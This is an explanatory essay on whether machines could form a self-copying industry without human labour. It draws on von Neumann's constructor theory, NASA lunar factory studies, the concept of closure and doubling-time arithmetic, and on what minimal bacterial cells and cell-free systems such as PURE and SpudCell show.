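# Self-Replicating Machines and Self-Sufficient Industry: What Full Automation Would Require

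## What would a self-copying industry have to do?

A self-copying industry is a set of machines, plants and power sources that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials, without human labour. No such industry exists. A factory today gets its machines from other factories, which buy their steel, chemicals and electricity from still other suppliers, and people work at every stage. Whether machines could do all of this without people is partly a question of logic and partly one of engineering and economics.

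In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation a machine would need to build a copy of itself. His answer was the universal constructor, a machine that can build anything describable in its set of parts. Space engineers had a practical reason to be interested, because sending workers and equipment to the Moon is expensive and a factory that grew there from local soil would avoid most of that cost. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published a NASA team's design for one. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), also at NASA, argued that robotics and 3D printing had since made a self-expanding space industry affordable. On a smaller scale, the RepRap project has worked since 2005 on a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Since about 2023, the question has interested writers on AI for two reasons.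 First, if robots and AI replace workers, the speed at which machines can make more machines may set the growth rate of the whole economy, which is the subject of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. Second, an AI population that needs human labour cannot outlast it, as Ajeya Cotra pointed out at the start of 2026.

### An electric motor, traced backwards

Most large machines contain electric motors, so a motor is a convenient place to start. *A scalable life cycle inventory of an electrical automotive traction machine* (Nordelöf, Grunditz and colleagues, 2017) lists 20 different materials in the most common type of electric-car motor. Steel cores, copper windings and permanent magnets produce the turning force. The motor also has a shaft, bearings, an aluminium housing and several sorts of insulation.

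The copper starts as ore that is usually less than one per cent metal. Crushers, a smelter and an electrolytic refinery turn it into pure copper, which a wire mill rolls and pulls through a series of narrower and narrower dies. The wire then needs insulation to keep the coils from short-circuiting. In the companion paper on manufacturing, Nordelöf and Tillman (2017) report that a kilogram of finished wire takes 43 grams of polyester enamel, 23 grams of the solvent xylene and half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Polyester film lines the slots that hold the windings, silicone rubber covers the leads, and a nylon cord ties the bundle together. Petrochemical plants make all of these materials, so the motor also depends on an oil or gas well, or on another source of carbon.

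The cores need electrical steel, an alloy with about 2% silicon and 0.4% aluminium. A steelworks makes the alloy and hot-rolls it into coils. Another mill then cleans the coils in sulphuric acid, cold-rolls them into thin sheet and heats the sheet to give it the right magnetic properties. For each tonne of sheet, this mill uses 1,140 kilograms of coil, 630 kilowatt-hours of electricity, 19 kilograms of acid and 12 kilograms of propane.

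The magnets have the longest recipe. One kilogram takes 830 grams of very pure iron, 310 grams of the rare-earth metal neodymium, 91 grams of the oxide of dysprosium (a scarcer rare earth), a little boron carbide and nickel, and 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The neodymium is made by electrolysis in molten salt. A magnet plant melts the alloy, cracks it with hydrogen, mills it into a powder of roughly five-micrometre grains, presses the powder in a strong magnetic field and bakes it in a vacuum at more than 1,000 °C until the grains fuse. The plant then cuts the magnets, treats them with dysprosium, plates them with nickel and magnetises them with a pulse that lasts less than a millisecond.

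Even bearings, which look simple by comparison, need balls and rings that are round to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The grinding machines that achieve this use precision bearings themselves.

The motor's supply chains lead back to motors, which turn the crushers at the copper mine, the rolls at the steel mill and the pumps at the chemical plant. The mill that rolls electrical steel contains steel, copper and bearings, and an earlier mill rolled that steel. Over its life, a mill rolls far more steel than it contains, and the surplus makes growth possible. Because the supply chains form loops, a self-copying industry has to contain every part of each loop.

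A self-copying industry also has to include things that an ordinary inventory can ignore. Nordelöf and Tillman's environmental study sensibly leaves out the steel mould that shapes the motor's aluminium housing, because one mould can last for up to a million castings and so adds almost nothing per motor. A self-copying industry would still have to make the mould, along with the tool steel and cutting machines needed to produce it. The equipment it needs depends partly on the production methods it chooses. For a run of a few hundred motors, a workshop can mill the housing from a solid block and cut the core sheets with a laser instead of an expensive punch. A small industry could use these methods and accept a higher cost per motor.

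A product's supply web is all the industries whose output goes, directly or through others, into making it. The best map of this web is an input-output table, a national account of what every industry buys from every other. *Input-Output Accounts* (2021), a leaflet from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), summarizes the contents as "Who sells what to whom". One column might show what steel mills bought in a year from coal mines, power companies, machine shops and other steel mills. According to BEA's *Guide to Interactive Industry Input-Output Accounts Tables*, the bureau also derives total requirements tables, which give the inputs needed directly and indirectly to deliver a dollar of output, so the electricity behind a motor includes what the copper smelter used. The most detailed version distinguishes 402 industry groups, but the entries are in dollars, and one group can cover thousands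 of different products. Purchases of long-lived machinery count as investment, not as inputs of the industry that uses the machines. Estimating how fast an industry could copy itself therefore requires adding figures for equipment and wear, as Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, does in *The AI industrial explosion* (2026).

### Closure, seeds and doubling times

Engineers call the degree to which a system can supply everything its own reproduction needs closure, measured from zero to 100%. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit with almost complete closure in making cars, since it took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished vehicles. To reproduce itself, the works would have had to make many more things, including blast furnaces, presses and a power station. A fully closed system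 still takes in ore and sunlight and gives off waste heat, but it collects and manages these flows itself.

Freitas and Gilbreath consider closure separately for matter, energy and information. Matter closure means the system can make all its own materials and parts. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the forms its machines need, such as intense heat for the magnet furnace and electricity for the enamelling machine. Information closure means it can supply its own instructions and control. A lunar factory that made all its own materials, parts and power but relied on operators on Earth to control it would lack only information closure.

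Human labour falls under more than one of these headings. A worker supplies judgement, which counts as information, and hands, which count as machinery. Replacing the worker with a robot removes the industry's dependence on that labour, but adds the robot's motors, sensors and chips to the list of things the industry has to make.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) add three tests that any design must pass: the system must make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. For example, a factory that contains 10,000 bearings and makes 5,000 a year can make the part, but it needs two years to equip a copy, however fast its other production lines run. If bearings also wear out after two years on average, the factory needs all the bearings it makes as replacements and has none left for the copy.

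Designers approach full closure by filling gaps. Each missing part needs a machine to make it, and that machine may contain other parts that the system cannot make. Freitas and Zachary state that this process ends only if each part needs, on average, less than one further part that is not yet on the parts list. At an average of 0.5, an initial list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. At 0.9 it grows to 10,000, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. The average should fall as the list lengthens, because each new machine is more likely to use shafts, screws and motors that are already on it. How quickly the average falls in real industry has to be measured.

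A part that the system cannot make and must import is called a vitamin part, by analogy with humans, who reproduce themselves but have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make. Early studies of space manufacturing, which Freitas and Merkle review, put attainable closure at 90 to 96%, with microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments among the likely imports. The plants in those studies made other products, not copies of themselves. Measuring closure by mass also makes a system look more self-sufficient than it is. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine of several tons may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. Importing a handful of chips can therefore spare a small system many tonnes of equipment, and the last few per cent of closure may be harder to reach than all the rest.

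The seed is the initial set of equipment from which a self-copying industry grows. The industry's doubling time is how long it takes to double its productive capacity. At a continuous growth rate *g*, this equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*. The doubling time is 23 years at 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, and one year at 69%. A seed of 100 tonnes, the NASA team's figure, would exceed 100,000 tonnes after ten doublings. If vitamin parts, which have to come from elsewhere, make up 4% of the mass of every copy, ten doublings require about 4,100 tonnes of imports, half of them during the last doubling. The supplier has to expand as fast as the system, or the system's growth slows to the supplier's pace.

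### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about self-copying industry often mix three claims, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is that the present world economy already reproduces itself with human labour. The second is that it could do so without human labour, and the third is that a much smaller system could reproduce itself.

The present economy reproduces itself, since earlier factories supplied the materials and machines for every factory now standing. Freitas and Merkle treat the factories of the United States as an existence proof of closure in matter and energy. American factories import much of what they use, so the proof holds only for the world as a whole. Some critics have objected that this economy includes people and would soon stop if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day abolish ageing,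 but that doesn't answer the objection for today's economy. They also reply that a system which makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating whether or not humans control it. That definition is fair, but it leaves the workers out of what has to be copied.

The evidence that industry could manage without workers is much weaker. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. Such a plant still buys its steel, copper and chips from suppliers that employ workers. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that artificial systems can reach full information closure, but a virus only copies bits inside computers that people build, power and repair, so it is weak evidence that machines could control a smelter without workers. In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder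 calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year, but the calculation assumes full automation. Binder grants that full automation may not happen and calls this a question about technology, not economics.

Freitas and Gilbreath state in the NASA report that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, proposes a nearly self-contained core of automated mines and factories that would trade with the wider economy for semiconductors and rare earths. One reader objected that nearly everything lies within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a separate core would have to match the economy of a large country. The essay's defence was that the core would be very big, but far smaller than present manufacturing, much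 of which makes consumer goods. Neither side estimated the core's size. The semiconductors and rare earths are also vitamin parts, so the core would be only partly closed even if it worked as described.

A self-copying industry can also be small without being automated, or the reverse. Freitas and Zachary mention that people might live in a lunar factory and help it reproduce, which would make it a small system that used human labour. The world economy might one day run without workers and still be impossible to shrink. An uncrewed factory on the Moon would have to be both small and automated, whereas an AI population on Earth could start from existing factories and would need only automation.

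## Does logic allow a machine to build itself?

An old objection to self-reproducing machines holds that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. If correct, this would rule out a self-copying industry of any size. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) explained why the objection seems plausible. A machine that builds another needs a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it, so it appears to contain more than the product does. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods they have become far more complex. Von Neumann wanted to resolve this conflict using imaginary machines because he could specify them completely, whereas nobody understood organisms well enough. After his death,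 Arthur Burks edited the book from lectures von Neumann gave in 1949 and a manuscript he left unfinished in about 1953.

The description also causes a difficulty. If a machine has to contain a full description of itself, that description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of itself, and so on without end. In a numerical version of this argument, von Neumann's manuscript considers a machine that fills a rectangle of *N* cells and a description that lists the state of every cell. The list needs one number for each cell, six more for the machine's size and position, and a punctuation mark after each number. That takes at least 2*N* + 12 cells, so the description cannot fit inside the machine.

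### Von Neumann's solution

Von Neumann avoided both difficulties by dividing the machine into four parts, none of which can reproduce by itself:

- The constructor, *A*, builds any machine from a description and a supply of parts.
- The copier, *B*, duplicates any description without acting on it.
- The controller, *C*, switches *A* and *B* on in turn.
- A tape carries a description of *A*, *B* and *C*.

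To reproduce, *C* first starts *A*, which follows the instructions on the tape to assemble a new *A*, *B* and *C*. Then *C* starts *B*, which copies the tape symbol by symbol and attaches the copy to the new machine. The result is two complete machines, each with its own tape. In the lectures, von Neumann put the copying first, but the order does not affect the logic.

The regress never starts, because the tape describes *A*, *B* and *C* but not itself. The new machine gets its tape by copying, which works the same way whatever the tape contains. A photocopier can duplicate the manual for a jet engine, although the engine is far more complicated than the photocopier. *B* can have a fixed size and still copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann called this the essential step, since it breaks the rule that a maker must be more complicated than the thing it makes. Living cells also both follow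 the instructions in their DNA and copy it. The argument is not circular, because he defined *A*, *B* and *C* to work with any machine's description and only afterwards gave them their own.

The tape can also describe a further machine, *D*, that plays no part in reproduction. The system then makes a *D* along with each copy of itself. A self-replicating industry would have to do the same to produce anything other than copies of itself. If a random error alters the part of the tape that describes *D*, the next generation will contain a changed *D* and pass on the changed tape. An error in the description of *A*, *B* or *C* usually leaves the offspring sterile, so most errors are fatal and a few are heritable, as in biology.

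Von Neumann concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only things simpler than itself, while a suitably organised machine with more parts can make others as complex as itself or more so. He had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was in the millions for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

### Floating parts and a grid of cells

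Von Neumann worked out this scheme in two different settings. In the first, now known as the kinematic model, the machine floats in a container among an unlimited supply of parts. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from notes and memories of lectures given in 1948. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine uses simple tests to identify each part it catches. For instance, a girder will not pass a signal, and a muscle shortens when stimulated. The tape is also made of girders, joined in a chain, where a joint with a side piece represents 1 and a joint without a side piece represents 0. Von Neumann ignored energy at this stage, though he thought of adding a battery to the list later. As Freitas and Merkle point out, he never finished designing this machine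 and never built it.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting that was easier to treat mathematically. The cellular model is an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states, and it builds another machine by extending an arm into blank cells and setting their states one at a time. Von Neumann completed most of the essential design before he stopped work, and Burks corrected the errors and supplied the rest.

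The result proves that self-reproduction is logically possible, but the grid makes construction very easy. Blank cells are everywhere, changing them uses no resources, and no object has to move. William Stevens later tested self-reproduction in a more physical simulation, where parts move and join together and the machine cannot create matter. He designed a programmable constructor that can build a replica of itself from 59,504 parts, of which 49,152 are memory. He concluded that movement and the conservation of matter do not prevent self-reproduction. His total is far below von Neumann's guess of millions, but the two men used different kinds of parts, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

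Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin, who points out that a "universal constructor" is universal only relative to some set of machines, and that it takes work to ensure that the constructor itself belongs to that set. Von Neumann got around this by considering only machines that are inactive until something starts them. In a real factory, McMullin's point becomes the problem of closure. He adds that simple replication requires far less than universality. A factory that could build only itself and a few products would be enough.

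### Copying without a description

Von Neumann gave two reasons for a machine to work from a description instead of examining and copying itself. The practical reason, from the lectures, is that a machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have been copied, whereas a tape can be read from one end to the other. The deeper reason, from the manuscript, is that to examine an active machine, the copier has to prod each part and observe the reaction, and the prodding may set off changes elsewhere. A tape stays the same while the copier reads it. He thought it very likely that any attempt to copy a machine directly would fail, and that success would lead to logical paradoxes.

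Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, designed an abstract system of moving parts in which a machine can reproduce without starting with a description of itself. The machine obtains the description by inspecting its own structure, and it can use only part of itself to store enough information to recover that description. Freitas and Merkle explain that, unlike von Neumann's cellular machine, it can reach all of its structure without being dismantled. In some versions, the machine uses each piece of information as it comes in instead of storing the description.

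A factory that copied itself by self-inspection would not need to carry a complete set of plans. However, Freitas and Merkle note that any characteristic the parent had acquired would reappear in the offspring. The factory would copy its worn bearings as well as its improvements, unless it had some record of what a good bearing should be.

### Crystals and loops

Von Neumann recognised that a naive definition of self-reproduction would include crystals, since a crystal in a solution makes more crystal. To exclude such trivial cases, he proposed that a self-reproducing system should also be able to undergo heritable mutations.

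In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton questioned whether a self-replicating machine must be a universal constructor, a standard that no known organism meets. He devised a small loop-shaped pattern that copies itself in a grid much like von Neumann's. Signals circulating in the loop direct the growth of a new loop, and the same signals pass into the new loop as its own instructions. The loop uses its information twice, as von Neumann's machine does, but it can build only copies of itself. This leaves it little room to evolve, although *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews later work in which similar patterns did evolve.

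There may be no single line between systems that replicate themselves and systems that don't. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Cornell University, regards self-replication as a continuum, according to The Engineer. The important question for an industry is how much of the work it does itself and how much its surroundings do for it. A self-copying industry would have to start with ore, whereas a crystal gets finished molecules from its surroundings, and these fit together without help.

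### What the laws of physics must permit

Von Neumann could choose rules for his grid that made construction possible, but a real machine has to work under the existing laws of physics. The physicist Eugene Wigner argued that those laws would have to be specially tailored for complex organisms to reproduce accurately. Marletto (2014) set out to refute this in *Constructor Theory of Life*. The physicist David Deutsch proposed constructor theory, which expresses the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again. Catalysts and robots come close, but they make errors and wear out. A transformation is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and how often a constructor could perform it.

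Marletto considers laws of physics that contain no design for living things. Under such laws, the raw materials available in practically unlimited numbers can perform only a few simple tasks, and only with limited accuracy. Left to themselves, they never produce a good constructor for anything more complicated. A universe that supplied ready-made bacteria, or had a force that copied a bacterium atom by atom, would break these conditions.

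She then asks what an accurate constructor would need in such a world. One of her examples is a factory that makes cars from raw materials. Nature provides no such factory, so the factory must break its task into smaller and smaller steps, until each is simple enough to happen without further instructions, as when aluminium oxidises in air. It therefore needs a recipe that specifies the sequence of steps, and general-purpose machinery that can carry them out. The machinery wears out, so something has to rebuild it before it fails. The recipe needs renewing too. If that required a second recipe, the second would require a third, and so on, so the recipe must be copied blindly, one small unit at a time.

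Copying also produces errors, which the factory must be able to correct. The recipe must therefore be digital, meaning that each unit takes one of a limited set of distinct values, like the letters of an alphabet. If units could take any value on a continuous scale, a slightly wrong value would look just as valid as the right one. A self-reproducing machine is the special case in which the recipe describes the machinery that copies it and carries it out, which is von Neumann's scheme.

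Marletto concludes that, given enough time and energy, the laws of physics need to meet only one non-trivial condition for accurate self-reproduction, which is to allow matter to store digital information. Real physics meets this condition, since DNA and computer memory both exist. Von Neumann had shown only that a separate, copied description is sufficient for self-reproduction, and Marletto argues that it is also necessary. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) restates this conclusion and adds that von Neumann's grid left open whether real physical laws allow self-reproduction. The paper suggests one way to test the wider theory, by measuring whether organisms or machines that hold up better in harsh conditions contain more of the relevant information.

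This seems to conflict with Laing's machine, which manages without a description. Marletto argues that even with a bacterium in front of it, a scanner could not reproduce it accurately from raw materials, because the scanner would have no standard for detecting its mistakes. Laing's machine avoids this problem because it is deterministic and made of discrete parts, so it does not face gradual wear or random error. Real factories face both, so they would need a description.

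However, "possible" here means only that the laws of physics do not forbid a machine from building itself. Marletto starts from raw materials, which is more demanding than starting from von Neumann's stock of finished parts, but she assumes that the constructor contains enough knowledge. She does not estimate how many steps lie between ore and robot, what equipment those steps require or how long they take.

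### Blocks, trains and cubes

Several people have built physical objects that copy themselves, always starting from finished parts. The first known examples date from 1957, when the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, cut two kinds of block, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite. According to Freitas and Merkle, the blocks slide along a track but cannot pass one another. Shaking the track does not make loose blocks join unless it also contains an interlocked pair. An AB pair then causes other loose blocks to link up as AB when they collide, while a BA pair produces more BA. To rule out ordinary chain reactions, the Penroses required that the same parts allow more than one design and that only copies of the existing "seed" could form. Lionel Penrose later built a more elaborate version whose seed was two linked columns of five blocks each. Once two more columns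 have joined it, the group splits down the middle into two copies of the seed.

In 1958 Homer Jacobson, a physicist at Brooklyn College, used model trains to demonstrate self-replication. His self-propelled cars came in two types, heads and tails, and circulated in random order round a loop with several sidings. Replication began only when he placed a head and a tail together on one siding. The head waited for another head to come past, then signalled its tail to switch that car onto the next siding. The pair caught a tail in the same way, completing a second train, which then began to assemble a third. The process stopped when the cars or sidings ran out. Freitas and Merkle stress how much the track contributed, including the spacing of the cars and the stops at the ends of the sidings. Jacobson also designed a version that would copy its plan onto a blank punched card for each new train,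 but he apparently never built it.

The best-known modern example is a robot from Lipson's laboratory, described in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues, 2005). It is a stack of cubes called Molecubes, each about the size of a fist and containing a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets (Weiss, Science News). The two halves of each cube swivel against each other along a diagonal plane, so the stack can bend over, pick up a new cube and put it down elsewhere. A stack of four built another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. The unfinished copy helped with its own assembly (Live Science, *New Robots Clone Themselves*), and power came through plates in the floor. The researchers had to keep putting new cubes at two feeding points.

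Two and a half minutes is therefore the time needed to stack four cubes, not a guide to how fast an industry could copy itself. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) makes the general point that when each part is already a complex machine, assembling the parts is easy compared with making them. Von Neumann gave a similar warning about his own method in 1949, saying that if the basic parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". Even with sensibly chosen parts, he said, he had set aside perhaps the more important half of the problem, which was how real matter comes to form such parts. His proof removes the objection that a machine cannot build its equal, but it doesn't explain where the parts come from. Each Molecube, for example, needs a microprocessor, and Molecubes cannot build the plant that makes one.

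## What do living cells prove?

Unlike the Molecubes, a bacterium makes its own parts. It takes in small molecules, turns them into thousands of kinds of larger ones, and within minutes or hours becomes two bacteria. Only cells are known to copy themselves completely from simple materials, so they are the best evidence that a self-copying industry is possible. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a factory has in common with a cell.

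### Von Neumann's machine inside a bacterium

*Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) explains that most of von Neumann's parts have a clear counterpart in the cell. DNA is the tape, and the copier is a group of proteins, chiefly DNA polymerases.

The constructor is harder to identify because the obvious candidate, the ribosome, cannot copy itself alone. A ribosome is a molecular machine that reads instructions and joins small molecules called amino acids into proteins. About two-thirds of a bacterial ribosome's mass is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and ribosomes cannot make RNA. RNA polymerase makes it, using DNA as a template, but RNA polymerase is a protein, so it needs ribosomes to make it. With some helper molecules, the two machines can make each other and every other protein in the cell. Those proteins then do the remaining work, such as digesting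 food and building the cell's outer membrane.

No single part of the cell corresponds to von Neumann's controller. Regulation is spread among many molecules and often depends on how many of each are present. For example, a bacterium has to start copying its DNA once for each division. One hypothesis is that it makes an initiator protein at the same rate as it grows, and starts copying when a fixed number of these molecules has built up at each starting point on the DNA. Jun and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had yet confirmed this directly.

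The cell also assembles ribosomes without anything like a robot arm. A ribosome's three RNA strands and roughly 55 proteins fold and bind to one another in a partly fixed order, with help from other proteins. Von Neumann put great effort into moving parts from place to place, but in a bacterium, diffusion (the random motion of molecules) moves them without the cell spending energy on it.

### Why ribosomes limit growth

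*Escherichia coli*, the best-studied bacterium, has a little over 4,000 genes. Most of them encode a protein, so the cell can make about 4,000 types. In a rich medium it doubles in 20 minutes, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*

Ribosomes make all of these proteins, including their own. In *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*, Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini (2024) use this to calculate a limit on how fast cells can grow. The proteins in one ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 21 a second, so making the protein for another ribosome takes about six minutes. A cell could double its ribosomes in that time if they made nothing else, but it would lack the enzymes that supply them and the membrane that encloses them.

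Real ribosomes spend only part of their time making ribosome parts. If a ribosome's proteins contain *N* amino acids, and it adds *k* amino acids a second and spends a fraction *f* of its time on ribosome parts, it takes *N*/(*kf*) seconds to make the protein for another ribosome. The biophysicist Jamie Williamson told Science News, in *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, that about a third of a bacterium's ribosomes are making ribosome parts at any moment. With *f* at one-third, the formula gives 18 minutes, close to the observed doubling time. The match is only rough. Between 15 and 20% of ribosomes are inactive, which slows growth. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) shows that ribosomes can also speed up growth by starting new copies before earlier ones have finished assembling.

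In steady growth, a cell makes proteins in roughly the proportions in which it already contains them, so Williamson's figure implies that ribosomes account for about a third of its protein. Jun and colleagues report that this share rises linearly with the growth rate when growth is moderate or fast. To grow quickly, a cell, like an industry, has to devote more of its output to the machines that make machines.

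DNA copying does not impose the same kind of limit. Copying the *E. coli* genome takes about 40 minutes, twice as long as the shortest doubling time. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* explains that the cell starts new rounds of copying before the last one has finished, so a newborn cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied for its own offspring. A factory can also overlap slow jobs, for instance by starting a second furnace while the first is still curing. Overlapping jobs avoids a delay, but it cannot add capacity to a ribosome that is already fully occupied.

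The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can grow faster than *E. coli*. *Protein production in Escherichia coli* gives a maximum growth rate of 4.4 per hour for *V. natriegens*, a doubling time of about nine and a half minutes. At the other extreme, some bacteria deep in the ocean crust take years to double, probably because they have so little energy to live on.

### How many genes does self-sufficiency take?

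Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute have tried to find the smallest set of genes that a cell can live on. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with an unusually small genome, and built a synthetic version of that genome with 901 genes. By disrupting genes at random and seeing which cells survived, they learned which genes they could remove. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA, and doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for its natural ancestor. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the smallest bacterium able to live in a medium without other cells.

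Its successor, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes. Restoring those few genes cut the doubling time to about 120 minutes, according to Mushegian and colleagues. A computer simulation covered by ScienceBlog in *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* follows the cell through a 105-minute life cycle. So the smallest set of parts that can reproduce is not the set that reproduces fastest, and a seed factory might also reproduce faster with some machines it could survive without.

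The Venter Institute's researchers built a working cell, syn3.0, without knowing what all of its genes do. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when syn3.0 was published in 2016, the precise functions of 149 genes were unknown, and nobody could assign 79 of these even a broad functional category. About 15% of the protein genes are still unexplained. Mushegian and colleagues compared the predicted shapes of these proteins with known protein shapes and suggested functions for about a quarter of them.

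These cells are small partly because they import so much. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* notes that *Mycoplasma* cannot make many of the molecules it needs, so its medium has to supply complex nutrients, including fatty acids and cholesterol. These nutrients are the equivalent of vitamin parts in self-copying industry. According to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, 212 of syn3A's 452 protein genes are for reading, copying and carrying out genetic instructions, and 143 are for metabolism and transport. The 212 genes, which do the work of von Neumann's constructor and copier, are nearly half the total. A cell that imports less also needs more genes for making its own molecules.

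Gene counts for other organisms fit this pattern. *On biochemical constructors and synthetic cells* (Maerkl, 2023) mentions a bacterium with 137 genes, *Nasuia deltocephalinicola*, which can live only inside a host that feeds it. The ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter ubique* has the smallest genome known for a free-living organism, with 1,354 genes, and even it lives on organic matter that other organisms have made.

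*Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium abundant in the oceans, lives on sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved salts. It builds itself from roughly 15 to 20 chemical elements, mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, with traces of metals such as iron and manganese. It has matter, energy and information closure in a cell less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Its most compact strains have roughly 1,700 to 1,900 genes, about four times as many as syn3.0. That is a modest increase, given that the additional chemistry lets it live without the rich broth syn3.0 needs.

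Photosynthetic bacteria grow more slowly than bacteria that eat organic matter. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, collected data on nearly 1,000 species and adjusted them all to 20 °C. For a cell with a dry mass of one picogram, their trend lines imply a minimum doubling time of about 15 hours for photosynthetic bacteria and about 1.6 hours for bacteria that eat organic matter. This gap combines the effect of making everything with the effect of living on light. *E. coli* gives a cleaner test, since it can make all its amino acids but grows faster when the medium supplies them, just as imports can help factories grow faster.

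### Can people build a system that remakes itself?

Cells show that complete closure exists, but not that engineers can design it. Biochemists are testing this with the PURE system, a mixture that makes proteins outside cells. It contains 36 purified proteins, ribosomes, and transfer RNAs, which carry amino acids to the ribosomes. The mixture makes whatever protein the added DNA encodes, so an obvious experiment is to add the DNA for its own ingredients.

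Progress has been quick. In 2020 Maerkl's group sustained as many as seven of the proteins at once. In 2025 another group sustained 20 of them through 20 rounds of dilution with fresh ingredients, and *Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs* reported that the system could keep running on transfer RNAs that it had made.

Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026), in *PURE makes PURE*, produced all 36 proteins in a single tube. Only the new proteins carried a chemical tag that sticks to magnetic beads, so the researchers could separate them from the old ones. They added the new proteins to a mixture that lacked all 36, along with fresh ribosomes and a gene for a fluorescent protein, and the mixture glowed.

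The original reaction contained 350 micrograms of the 36 proteins but yielded only 28 micrograms of new ones, or 8%. A system that replaced only 8% of its proteins each generation would have less than 1% of the starting amount after two. Freitas and Zachary's tests require a system to make every part and to make enough of each. For these proteins, PURE comes close to passing the first test but fails the second by a factor of 12. Even the first result is uncertain, because the supplied ribosomes often carry traces of the other proteins, and this contamination could have hidden the failure of some of the 36.

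The 8% also leaves out the ribosomes, which are the hardest part to make. *Single-step in vitro reconstitution of the Escherichia coli ribosome* reported in 2026 that purified ribosome parts will assemble in one step with the help of two extra proteins, but those parts came from living cells. Avidan, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates*, made all 33 proteins and both RNA strands of the ribosome's larger half from DNA in the PURE system. The parts formed partly built structures but not working ribosomes. Other researchers have assembled working ribosomes from newly made parts, but only in an extract of crushed *E. coli*, which contains helpers that nobody has fully listed.

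SpudCell, which a University of Minnesota team led by Kate Adamala announced in July 2026, combines more of a cell's functions than any earlier attempt to build a cell from scratch. It is a fatty bubble containing DNA and purified proteins, and it grows, copies its DNA and divides. It has no genes for metabolism or ribosomes, so the researchers feed it smaller bubbles that carry sugar, enzymes, transfer RNA and *E. coli* ribosomes (Quanta Magazine, *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*). After five divisions, one of their makers says, the cells are "limping along a little bit" (Scientific American, *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*). By then only about 30% have the full genome, because it is split across seven circles of DNA and nothing ensures that each daughter cell gets one of each.

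The designers in these projects have a working example to copy, a nearly complete parts list, and parts that evolution has already refined, yet they still cannot build a system that makes all of its own parts. An engineer who wants a self-copying factory has no working example, but can at least see and handle the parts.

### From bacteria to factories

Cells show that something can make all its own parts without being enormous or needing rare materials. They also show that one general-purpose machine can make thousands of different parts from a few ingredients, since the ribosome builds a cell's proteins from only 20 kinds of amino acid. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, uses this as a model for a self-copying machine on the Moon, with 3D printers in place of ribosomes.

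The main difference, which Ellery also describes, is that organisms grow materials such as wood molecule by molecule, whereas engineers process metals with heat and then assemble the pieces at a much larger scale. A cell's chemistry runs in water at mild temperatures, so the cell can make its reaction vessel from the same soft materials as the rest of itself. A steelworks needs a furnace lining that can withstand molten metal, and another plant to make that lining. These differences don't rule out a closed industry based on metal, but they mean we can infer little from the gene count of *Prochlorococcus* about how many machines such an industry would need.

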